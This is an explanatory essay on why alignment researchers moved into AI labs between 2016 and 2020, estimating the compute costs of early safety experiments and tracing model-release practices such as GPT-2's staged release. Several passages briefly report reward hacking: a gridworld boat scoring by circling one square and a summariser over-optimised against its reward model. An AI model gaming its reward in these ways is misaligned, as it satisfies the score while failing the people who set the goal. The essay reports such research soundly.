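# Why alignment researchers joined AI labs, 2016–2020: computing power, pay, funding and access to models

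## Who moved into the AI labs between 2016 and 2020, and what else could they have done?

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The difficulty starts when someone gives a powerful system a goal that is easy to write down. The system pursues it very hard, and the result fits the wording but not what the person wanted. Jan Leike, then a researcher at DeepMind, described the problem this way to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Most people at the time called the work AI safety research, but Leike did not much like that name because it suggested that all other AI research was unsafe.

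In 2016, someone who wanted to do alignment research could join one of the frontier labs, which built the most capable AI systems of the time. These were DeepMind in London and Google Brain, both part of Google's parent company Alphabet, and OpenAI in San Francisco. They could also join a nonprofit or university group that studied safety without building such systems, or start a doctorate. Between 2016 and 2020, many chose a lab.

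Four material reasons might explain why alignment researchers joined AI labs. Researchers may have needed more computing power than an outside organisation could buy, or wanted the higher salaries. Donors may have given nonprofits and universities too little money to create enough posts. Or the models most worth studying may have been available only inside the labs.

### What each place offered

The OpenAI safety team's central project was learning from human feedback, which means training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written score. DeepMind shared in the early work. Leike described the two labs' joint experiment as having three parts. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned from those picks to score other behaviour as the person would judge it. An ordinary reinforcement-learning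 algorithm, which learns by trial and error, then trained the robot to raise that score. A few hundred comparisons taught a hopping leg to do a backflip, which is surprisingly hard to capture in a formula, as Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI told Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*. If people stopped giving feedback while the robot went on learning, however, it drifted into movements that the predictor had not been trained on, and the predictor gave them confident but wrong scores.

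Google Brain did basic research across the full range of uses for machine learning and was less interested in general-purpose agents. Catherine Olsson, an engineer there, worked on a team that studied adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person would still label them the same way but a classifier labels them differently. She considered this a toy problem, but a useful one, because adversarial examples are evidence that a system has not learned the concepts its makers hoped it would.

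The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, was the oldest of the outside organisations. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known research was mathematical, and much of it concerned decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. Leike thought a doctorate in logic was the natural preparation for MIRI's agenda. By 2016 MIRI also had a small machine-learning team and was hiring. Its *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced that Abram Demski would take up a research fellowship after finishing his doctorate, and that the data scientist Ryan Carey was joining the machine-learning team.

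Olsson told her interviewers that proving theorems in decision theory and training agents by reinforcement learning were completely different types of work. She saw "AI safety" as the name of a community more than of a field. A researcher choosing between MIRI and OpenAI was therefore also choosing between two kinds of research, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of higher pay or more computing power.

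The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which dated from 2005. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* counted around 24 people, including research associates and support staff. Technical AI safety was one of four research areas, alongside AI strategy, biotechnology risk and broad questions about humanity's long-term future, and FHI planned to give strategy more weight in 2017. Its technical work was already close to DeepMind's. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind had devised a way for people to interrupt certain learning agents repeatedly without the agents learning from the interruptions, and researchers from the two organisations met every week.

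Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) presented CHAI's research as work towards "solving the problem of control" and counted training students among its contributions. One of those students, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, tried to build frameworks in which a system allows for uncertainty about its objective. Joining the university group at CHAI therefore often meant doing a doctorate there.

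A doctorate was an alternative to a lab job for some people and the way in for others. Leike said that researchers usually needed one, but that it wasn't strictly required for research engineers, who build and run the experiments. Ziegler got a lab job without finishing a doctorate, which might have taken him four to seven years. As an undergraduate he had worked on formal verification, helping to prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to a doctorate in machine learning although he had almost no experience of the subject, and he went on leave after two weeks. Some months later he spent about six weeks reading key papers and reproducing a handful of them. OpenAI then hired him, and MIRI also made him an offer.

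### How many people there were

In a guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar estimated the size of the field, which spent perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of that year, MIRI was the largest technical group, with 7 research fellows. He estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of 3 to 4 full-time people, most of whom had arrived at the very end of the year. That estimate was based on anecdotes about hiring that the company had not confirmed. For OpenAI and Google Brain he gave 0.5 to 1.5, but didn't make clear whether he meant each lab or the two together.

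That adds up to between 10.5 and 14 people, at least half of them at MIRI. The total leaves out FHI's technical researchers and the academics who held grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, so the labs' actual share was even smaller. Anyone who chose a lab in 2016 was leaving most of the field to join a small group. Leike interviewed with all three of DeepMind's founders because the safety team he was applying to hardly existed yet.

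Safety was also a small part of the labs. OpenAI had 45 people, according to its *Team update*, an undated notice from about the start of 2017; even the top of Farquhar's range would make safety about 3 per cent of that. In November 2018 Ziegler put the OpenAI safety team at about six, with a couple more due to join. The team had just opened a post for a software engineer that required no background in machine learning. By April 2019, when Geoffrey Irving gave the talk *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving 2019), the team had four subteams: Reflection, which asked people questions to learn what they wanted; Clarity, which tried to interpret what goes on inside neural networks; Robustness; and Foresight, which studied how networks change as they grow.

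### Moves from outside into a lab

Leike earned a doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University, then spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at FHI. He left for DeepMind in late 2016 but remained an associate at FHI. DeepMind hired Victoria Krakovna and Pedro Ortega around the same time, as Business Insider reported, quoting a tweet by Krakovna. She had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In FLI's short profile *Victoria Krakovna*, she traced her interest in safety to graduate school.

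Olsson spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University and left with a master's degree. OpenAI first hired her for a limited period, according to its *Team update August*, whose contents date it to 2016. In an early 2017 notice, OpenAI listed her and Paul Christiano, both former interns, as full-time employees. Christiano went to OpenAI after a doctorate in Berkeley's theory group, according to his website, and led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

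Rohin Shah was the last to move. He began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2014 and, according to his CHAI profile (*Rohin Shah*), joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that safety mattered. In July 2020, CHAI announced that he would join DeepMind (CHAI, 2020).

| Researcher | Came from | Went to | When | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine Olsson | Unfinished doctorate, New York University | OpenAI | August 2016 (temporary); early 2017 (full-time) | OpenAI; OpenAI |
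| Jan Leike | Postdoctoral post, FHI | DeepMind | Late 2016 | Wiblin and Harris; Future of Humanity Institute |
| Victoria Krakovna | Harvard doctorate; co-founder of FLI | DeepMind | Late 2016 | Business Insider, quoting her |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley doctorate, then an OpenAI internship | OpenAI | Early 2017 | OpenAI; Christiano |
| Daniel Ziegler | Stanford doctorate, on leave after two weeks | OpenAI | Mid-2018 | Wiblin and Harris |
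| Rohin Shah | Berkeley doctorate, CHAI | DeepMind | Announced July 2020 | CHAI |

Of the six, only Leike gave up a research job at an outside organisation. Krakovna had helped to start one, and the other four came more or less straight from graduate school, two of them without the degree. None of the six had been on MIRI's staff, although Farquhar listed MIRI, FHI and FLI among the organisations that had lost key researchers to DeepMind and OpenAI. These cases don't fit well with the idea that labs took their researchers from nonprofits, because most of the six were starting their careers and had not yet taken a job anywhere.

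These researchers also had real alternatives to the labs. CHAI's announcement about Shah covered two fellow students who stayed in universities. Jaime Fernández Fisac became an assistant professor at Princeton, and Hadfield-Menell accepted a similar post at MIT. Demski and Carey had chosen MIRI in the same year that Leike chose DeepMind. The fraction of the field that joined labs can't be inferred from six people known for having done so, and a list of MIRI's recruits would give the opposite impression.

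### Moves between labs

Several well-known researchers were already working at a lab when they moved, so they had chosen between a lab and an outside organisation earlier.

Dario Amodei, a main co-author of the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, which announced his arrival in August 2016. He may have started some months earlier, since OpenAI wrote in its *Organizational update* of late 2020 that he was leaving after nearly five years. Olsson had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain by November 2018.

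Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Olah joined Google Brain in 2015, began as an intern and stayed for three years. He had dropped out of a mathematics degree after about a year, so he did not come through a doctorate. The forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* shows that he then worked at OpenAI, since a commenter there passed on Olah's announcement that he was leaving too. Neither source is his own account, and neither gives the date he moved to OpenAI.

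Irving worked at all three labs, first Google Brain, then OpenAI, then DeepMind, according to LawZero's biography, *Geoffrey Irving*, which gives no years. His slides place him at OpenAI in April 2019, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he recalled arguing with Amodei at OpenAI's blackboards in 2018 or 2019.

| Researcher | Left | Joined | When | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
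| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | By August 2016 | OpenAI |
| Catherine Olsson | OpenAI | Google Brain | By November 2018 | Wiblin and Harris |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | OpenAI | Between about 2018 and 2020 | Fortune; *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* (both second-hand) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain | OpenAI | By April 2019 | LawZero; Irving |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind | After April 2019 | LawZero |
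| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI | Around the end of 2020 | *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* (second-hand) |

These moves are weak evidence of what first drew people into labs. All three labs had far more computing power than a nonprofit and trained their own models, so they differed less from each other in these two respects than they did from MIRI.

### OpenAI as a nonprofit

For most of the period, the choice between OpenAI and MIRI was legally a choice between two nonprofits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and Amodei, Olsson, Christiano and Ziegler had all arrived before 2019. That year it created a capped-profit company, in which investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their money, and the nonprofit kept control. After a further restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls the business.

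OpenAI differed from MIRI, FHI and CHAI in running large AI engineering projects in-house. When Ziegler arrived in 2018, one large team was training agents to play the video game Dota 2 and another was working on a robotic hand. Most of the organisation was trying to advance AI through research and large-scale engineering, and Ziegler said the safety team tried to apply those advances to alignment.

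## What did alignment experiments cost in computing power?

OpenAI's Dota 2 agents and robotic hand used a great deal of computing power. The safety team worked alongside those projects, but its own experiments used very little at first.

An experiment's cost can be estimated by multiplying the number of processors by the hours they ran and by the hourly rental price of one processor that year. The processors are nearly always graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games that turned out to suit neural networks. Researchers often count in GPU-days, each equal to one GPU running for 24 hours. Labs may have paid less than the rental price, because they owned chips or had negotiated discounts. But the rental price is roughly what a university or nonprofit would have paid, so it's more useful for a researcher choosing between a lab and one of those institutions.

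*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which describes training agents to play old Atari games and control simulated robots, gives the cost of an Atari run in a footnote. Each run used a machine with 16 CPUs and one Nvidia K80 GPU, which cost about $700 a month on Google's cloud. Training took about a day, so the compute for one run cost around $25. The 5,000 or so human judgements took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, more than the compute.

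Christiano and colleagues needed many runs for their paper, though. For each of seven games, they trained one agent on real human feedback, three at each of several levels of artificial feedback, and three on the game's true score. They also repeated the training with parts of the method removed. These experiments came to roughly 200 runs and $5,000, excluding failed attempts. Even if failures and tuning had multiplied the cost by five, the total would have been $25,000.

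### A worked case: summarising Reddit posts

Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same idea to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wanted a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts that people would prefer to the posters' own.

They began with a base model, which OpenAI had already trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The larger of their two main models had 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on more than 100,000 posts with summaries. Hired labellers then made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. A reward model learned from these, as the reward predictor had in the earlier experiment, and reinforcement learning trained the summary writer to raise this score:

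R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model writing the summary gives to it, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the same model gave it before reinforcement learning. The second term penalizes drifting away from the earlier model, into text on which the reward model's scores can't be trusted. A larger β makes the penalty stronger.

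The formula also partly explains why the experiment needed so much computing power. Training has to keep four networks of about the same size in memory: the model that writes the summaries, the reward model, a frozen copy of the earlier model, and a value network that estimates how well an unfinished summary will score. At four bytes per parameter, one 6.7-billion-parameter network fills 27 gigabytes, so four fill more than 100. The Nvidia V100, a standard chip for this work at the time, had 16 or 32 gigabytes, so nobody could have run the experiment this way on a single GPU, even with unlimited time.

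Stiennon and colleagues reported that the reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours. They didn't name the GPU. In 2020, renting a V100 cost about $1.50 an hour from Lambda, a small cloud company, and about $3 from Amazon. If they used V100s, the run would have cost about $11,500 to $23,000 at those prices.

The paper also lists five smaller policies, each with 1.3 billion parameters. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the summary writer.) If computing time rises in proportion to model size, each of these took about 62 GPU-days, and all six policies together took about 630, at a cost of $23,000 to $45,000. The reward models needed much less computing time. Training a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on one pass through the comparisons would take little more than one GPU-day on efficiently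 used V100s, although the team tried at least seven learning rates and several random starting points. The computing time used by failed runs is unknown.

Labelling was a comparable expense. The training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and 3,000 hours at the US minimum wage would be about $22,000. For a fair test of their method, Stiennon and colleagues wanted to compare it with a model trained on summaries that people had spent just as much time writing, but they gave this up because they judged the writing prohibitively expensive. At least for this comparison, the scarce resource inside OpenAI was skilled human labour.

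Some of the paper's most useful results for alignment didn't need the larger model either. Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The team also tested what happens when a model is trained too heavily to score well on an imperfect reward model. Summaries improved for a while and then got worse, until the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less. That test used a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, a run at this size cost between $2,200 and $4,500.

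### Other safety papers from the labs

Most safety papers of the period gave no figure for compute, so any estimate has to rely on the size of the networks and the length of training.

Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of tiny worlds, each made of a few dozen squares, to show how an agent can go wrong. In one, a boat that is supposed to race around a track can earn just as many points by moving back and forth over a single square. The agents were neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes. The team trained two algorithms in each world, running each one from 20 random starting points for a million steps at a time. With about nine worlds, that makes about 360 runs. If each run took an hour on the machine from the Atari experiments, the total cost would be about $350. This estimate is probably too high, because the machine could have handled several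 runs at once.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue over a question while a person judges which of them gave the more useful and truthful information. Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier replaced the human judge and saw only a few pixels of each image, chosen by the debaters. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Two days on the Atari machine, at a cost of about $50, should be enough for networks this small. Most of the paper was theory, which needed no GPUs.

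Interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a network, could be just as cheap. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in 2017, while Olah was at Google Brain. Their method starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that one chosen part of an image classifier responds more strongly. The resulting picture hints at what that part detects. They studied GoogLeNet, a classifier with about 7 million parameters that Google had already trained, so they didn't have to train a large model. If each picture took a minute, a thousand would cost about $16.

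The computing cost is hardest to estimate for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the forerunner of the Reddit work. The team trained the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For the style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text 86 per cent of the time. The summarising models mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which kept the summaries accurate but wasn't what the team wanted.

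Two ways of estimating the compute for a run by Ziegler and colleagues give similar answers. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes runs on the smallest GPT-2, including a baseline with Ziegler's method, that took about five days on two V100s, or 10 GPU-days. The 774-million-parameter model is six to seven times larger, so a run on it might take 60 to 70 GPU-days. Scaling down from the 320 GPU-days of the later Reddit experiment, and allowing for twice as many training episodes, gives about 74. At 70 GPU-days, a run would cost between $2,500 and $5,000. This may be too high for the style tasks, since at least one run seems to have finished overnight. Ziegler and colleagues recalled that a bug once trained a model to write the worst text it could while they were asleep, and that they found out only when the run had finished.

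| Paper | Task | Model size | Compute reported | Estimated cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Playing Atari games from human comparisons | Small image-processing networks | One K80 machine for about a day per run | $25 per run; about $5,000 for the Atari results |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Testing agents in gridworlds | Two hidden layers of 100 nodes | Not reported | About $350 for all runs |
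| Olah and colleagues, 2017 | Making pictures of what parts of a classifier detect | About 7 million parameters | Not reported | About $16 per thousand pictures |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Debating the identity of a digit | Small classifier | Not reported | About $50 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing and summarising text | 774 million parameters | Not reported | $2,500–$5,000 per run |
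| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summarising Reddit posts | 6.7 billion parameters | 320 GPU-days for the largest run | $11,500–$23,000 for that run |

The estimates for papers that didn't report their compute could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. That wouldn't change the comparison much, because the largest experiment in the table used several hundred times as much compute as the smallest.

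### The base model underneath

The computing figure for the Reddit experiment leaves out the training of its base model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Stiennon and colleagues reported training the base model for 200 to 300 billion tokens. For 6.7 billion parameters, that means between 8 × 10²¹ and 1.2 × 10²² operations.

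Lambda assumed that a V100 GPU could sustain 28 trillion operations a second when it estimated the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020. At that rate, training the 6.7-billion-parameter base model would have taken 3,300 to 5,000 GPU-days and cost $120,000 to $360,000, at least ten times as much as the largest alignment run that used it.

Counting that whole sum as a cost of alignment research would be unfair, because OpenAI was training such models anyway and other teams used them too. The safety team could use an existing model at almost no extra cost. An outsider who couldn't obtain an equivalent model would have had to pay the full cost of training one before starting the experiment.

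### The largest training runs of the time

In May 2018, OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. The main chart showed a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the rate Moore's law describes for chips, it would have grown only sevenfold.

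Amodei and Hernandez had chosen well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend described the most compute-intensive experiments in AI, not typical ones. The gridworlds, published in the same year as AlphaGo Zero, used so little compute that they would hardly have shown up on the chart.

Estimates of what AlphaGo Zero cost vary widely. Dan Huang, an engineer, priced Google's chips at their public rental rate and arrived at about $35 million. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of the time used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Another estimate comes from counting operations. AlexNet took about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much, or 1,600. GPT-3 took 3,640, and Lambda estimated its cost at $4.6 million, based on 355 years of a single V100 at $1.50 an hour. At the same price per operation, AlphaGo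 Zero would have cost about $2 million. Most of the gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about the price of a chip and how much of its capacity a run uses.

Even so, at the same rental price, training GPT-3 cost about 400 times as much as the largest run in the Reddit experiment and roughly 180,000 times as much as one Atari run.

Ryan Carey, whom MIRI had hired for its machine-learning team in 2016, doubted that experiments could keep growing so fast. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) put the doubling time for compute at 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and argued that experiments would soon become too expensive if this continued. He was right about the next few years, at least judging by GPT-3. It appeared about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used little more than twice the compute. If the trend had continued, the largest run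 would have grown about 500-fold.

### What an outside organisation could have afforded

A nonprofit or university group with a budget of $3 million a year could have paid for the compute behind every alignment experiment in the table. The Atari results would have taken less than 0.2 per cent of that budget, and the largest Reddit run less than 1 per cent. Even if the whole Reddit project used ten times as much compute as that run, it would have taken 4 to 8 per cent.

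Training the 6.7-billion-parameter base model would have taken another 4 to 12 per cent of the year's budget. A group could have done that once, but it would have had less money for researchers. It could not have afforded to train GPT-3, because Lambda's estimate for a single training run was more than the year's budget.

Berkeley's CHAI worked with the 2017 method. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a reproduction of the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment, created in November 2019, under CHAI's GitHub account. The listing doesn't show how many experiments CHAI ran with it, but at $25 a run, the cost of compute was unlikely to be the obstacle.

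Using a large number of GPUs requires skilled staff as well as money for rent. Someone has to divide the model among the GPUs, keep them all busy and find out why a run has crashed. Stiennon and colleagues thanked six people by name, "and many others", for improving OpenAI's computing infrastructure. They also thanked Scott Gray for writing fast low-level code for the GPUs, and four more colleagues for training and evaluating the base models. A small nonprofit could have rented the same chips but would have struggled to find a dozen specialists to help for a few weeks.

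The code that OpenAI released with the 2019 paper worked only with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but even that was difficult to run on limited hardware. When engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, tried to run the code years later, it wouldn't fit on one V100 GPU. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* explains that the code split a large batch of text across eight GPUs and couldn't process it in smaller pieces. An experienced engineer could add that feature with modest effort, but its absence could lead a doctoral student with one GPU to choose another project.

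### Did compute divide universities from companies?

Several researchers have looked for the effect of compute across AI as a whole. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to study who published more at the big AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning took off, than they would have without it. They estimated this with a synthetic control, which builds a comparison group from cases that deep learning didn't affect.

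Large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 gained ground, while universities ranked from 201 to 500 lost ground. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the split to unequal access to computing power and supported this with an analysis of the papers' topics. Elite universities also had more money, better-known researchers and closer ties to companies, all of which could have helped them in the same years, so the cause is less certain than the split.

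For alignment researchers, a university's rank matters more than the overall trend. CHAI was at Berkeley and FHI was at Oxford, and both universities were in the group that gained. The people in the previous section were not choosing between the universities that lost most.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied notable machine-learning models rather than conference papers. They grouped the models by the type of institution that built them and the compute used in training, and examined the most compute-intensive models of each period separately. Academic-only teams had become less common in the topics that needed the most compute, especially foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many uses. Academics increasingly used models that companies had already trained and released. Besiroglu and colleagues also noted that university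 groups might lack engineers who specialised in the hardware, a problem similar to the one in the Reddit experiment.

This fits the distinction between an alignment experiment and its base model. Academics fell behind in building the largest models, but they could still do research on models others had built. The study shows that the divide and the decline in academic teams happened together, but not how many researchers left universities because of the divide. Some may have left for higher pay and taken their projects with them.

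In 2023, Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents generally saw talent as a tighter limit on their work than compute. The survey covered AI researchers in general, though, and came several years after the 2016–2020 moves to AI labs. The responses may also understate how much compute limits research, because someone with two GPUs usually plans projects for two GPUs and may not think of compute as a constraint.

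### Compute for the work to come

Compute may still have been a motive for joining a lab, even though these early experiments were cheap. A researcher who joined in 2017 could have expected alignment experiments to become far more expensive and wanted to be at a lab that could afford them when they did.

A training run using human feedback cost about $25 in 2017, perhaps a few thousand dollars in 2019 and between $11,500 and $23,000 in 2020. The cost doubled roughly every four months over a little more than three years, not much slower than the compute used in the largest training runs Amodei and Hernandez studied. These figures come from only three projects, and the biggest jump came from switching from games to language, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Still, anyone who expected the method to be applied to large language models had good reason to expect higher costs.

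Researchers also had scientific reasons to want larger models. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Doubling a model's size raised its accuracy at predicting people's choices by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of human comparisons raised it by about 1.1. The best reward models were approaching the accuracy of a single human labeller. Some alignment problems may also appear only in more capable models. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were interested in learning from human feedback "more generally and at larger computational scale" than a similar project elsewhere.

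But all of this evidence comes from people who were already at OpenAI. Amodei had been there for about two years when he published his analysis of compute, and Ziegler for about a year when his paper came out. Their work shows that they cared about scale by then, but they could have learned this on the job. To count as a reason for joining, the expectation of rising costs would have to appear in what researchers wrote or told others before they accepted the offer. It would also have to explain why they didn't wait, since a researcher who wanted only the compute could have run $25 experiments at a university in 2017 and applied to a lab when costs rose.

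Even the gridworlds now take more computing power. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test of language models in the small worlds that Leike's team had built nine years earlier. The researchers gave each model the grid as text and told it which character it controlled and what moves it could make, but not what the goal was. They stopped each episode after 50 steps because of "computational concerns", whereas Leike's team had let the boat race run for 100 in 2017. The worlds were still small, but the agent was now a language model, which had to process the text of the grid again for every move.

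## What could researchers use only from inside a lab?

An outside organisation with a few million dollars could pay for alignment experiments, but it could not rent a model that a lab kept private. This was a stronger reason to join a lab in 2020 than in 2016, when labs shared much more.

A lab can share a system by publishing a paper that describes the method, releasing the code, or releasing the weights, which are the values that training gave to the model's parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model the same day, while researchers who have only the paper must first write the code and repeat the training.

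### Rebuilding AlphaGo

DeepMind explained the method behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but did not release the program. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes how outsiders tried to copy it and met a major obstacle that lasted until DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. DeepMind did not release the code or weights for AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess, but it gave enough detail for others to build something similar if they made a few assumptions. By late 2017 volunteers had released a chess version and were asking the public to help train it.

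Companies copied the method with more hardware. Facebook's ELF OpenGo became superhuman after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). That much compute would cost $1 million to $2 million at 2020 rental prices for a V100 GPU. Facebook released its program, and the Chinese company Tencent released PhoenixGo with a trained network that *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists as available. The cost then fell quickly. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which learned about 50 times as efficiently as Facebook's program. KataGo's developer tested it against rival networks that anyone could download.

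By early 2019, a researcher could study a superhuman Go program without working for DeepMind. DeepMind's staff had access about two years earlier, but none of the labs' early alignment papers depended on that early access. Those papers used small networks trained from scratch or a classifier that Google had released.

Language models were open too. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* lists four that researchers were already adapting to other tasks: ULMFiT from the teaching group fast.ai, ELMo from the Allen Institute for AI, BERT from Google and the first GPT from OpenAI. It calls OpenAI's next model, GPT-2, the end of the company's "love affair with open source".

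### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest of four sizes at first. It released the others in order of size over nine months, which gave it time to look for misuse at each stage.

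| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it still withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124-million-parameter model, a paper and code for generating text | The three larger models, the training code and the training text |
| May | 355-million-parameter model, samples of text from all four sizes and part of the training text | The two larger models |
| August | 774-million-parameter model, a report and a standard agreement for sharing models | The largest model |
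| November | 1.5-billion-parameter model and a detector for its text | Most of the training text |

Five of the six researchers whose first moves into a lab appear above had joined before February 2019. They could have wanted access to withheld language models only if they expected labs to start withholding them. OpenAI had given some warning in its 2018 charter, writing that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. Ziegler joined a few months later, but the other four had chosen a lab by early 2017.

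A few outsiders could use the larger models before the public could. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists four partners. Cornell University studied whether generated disinformation fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists might use the models. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect generated text. None of these projects was alignment research in the sense of teaching a system to pursue what people intend.

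Some partners received the model itself, while others received only a secure way to sample from it. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI approved each use in advance and expected a progress report every four weeks. Partners had to submit a manuscript for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited. Solaiman and colleagues called the negotiations extensive, and a small nonprofit without a lawyer might well have given up.

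Other people trained their own copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described how he did it in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never used GPT-2's type of network before, or the Google chips he trained his copy on. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the work. He had to guess several of OpenAI's training settings and never worked out how OpenAI had fitted its training method into the chips' memory. Leahy planned to publish the full model on 1 July 2019 unless someone persuaded him not to, but he withheld it after talking to other researchers.

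Two master's students at Brown University did publish theirs later that year. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language modelling before. The students adapted the code for Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, and collected their own version of OpenAI's training text. On most test texts, their model predicted words about as well as OpenAI's. They tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team about missing details, without success. Their dataset stayed in use longer than the model. People were still downloading it almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

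The Brown students estimated that the compute cost about $50,000, which an outside organisation with a budget of $3 million could have afforded. They and Leahy paid nothing for most of their compute, because Google lent them the chips through a research programme. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Lab employees mainly gained earlier access to models. Ziegler and colleagues published their work on learning from human feedback in September 2019, using the 774-million-parameter model that OpenAI had made public only a month earlier. They must have done much of the work before outsiders could use it.

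### GPT-3 and the interface

OpenAI didn't plan to release GPT-3's weights. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. From June 2020, approved customers could use it through an application programming interface (API), which let them send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's reply.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights. Sales would help pay for its research, including safety research. Few organisations could run such a large model. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused an interface, but it could not take back published weights. The point about size was fair, since GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an outside organisation would have needed at least eleven 32-gigabyte V100s just to load it.

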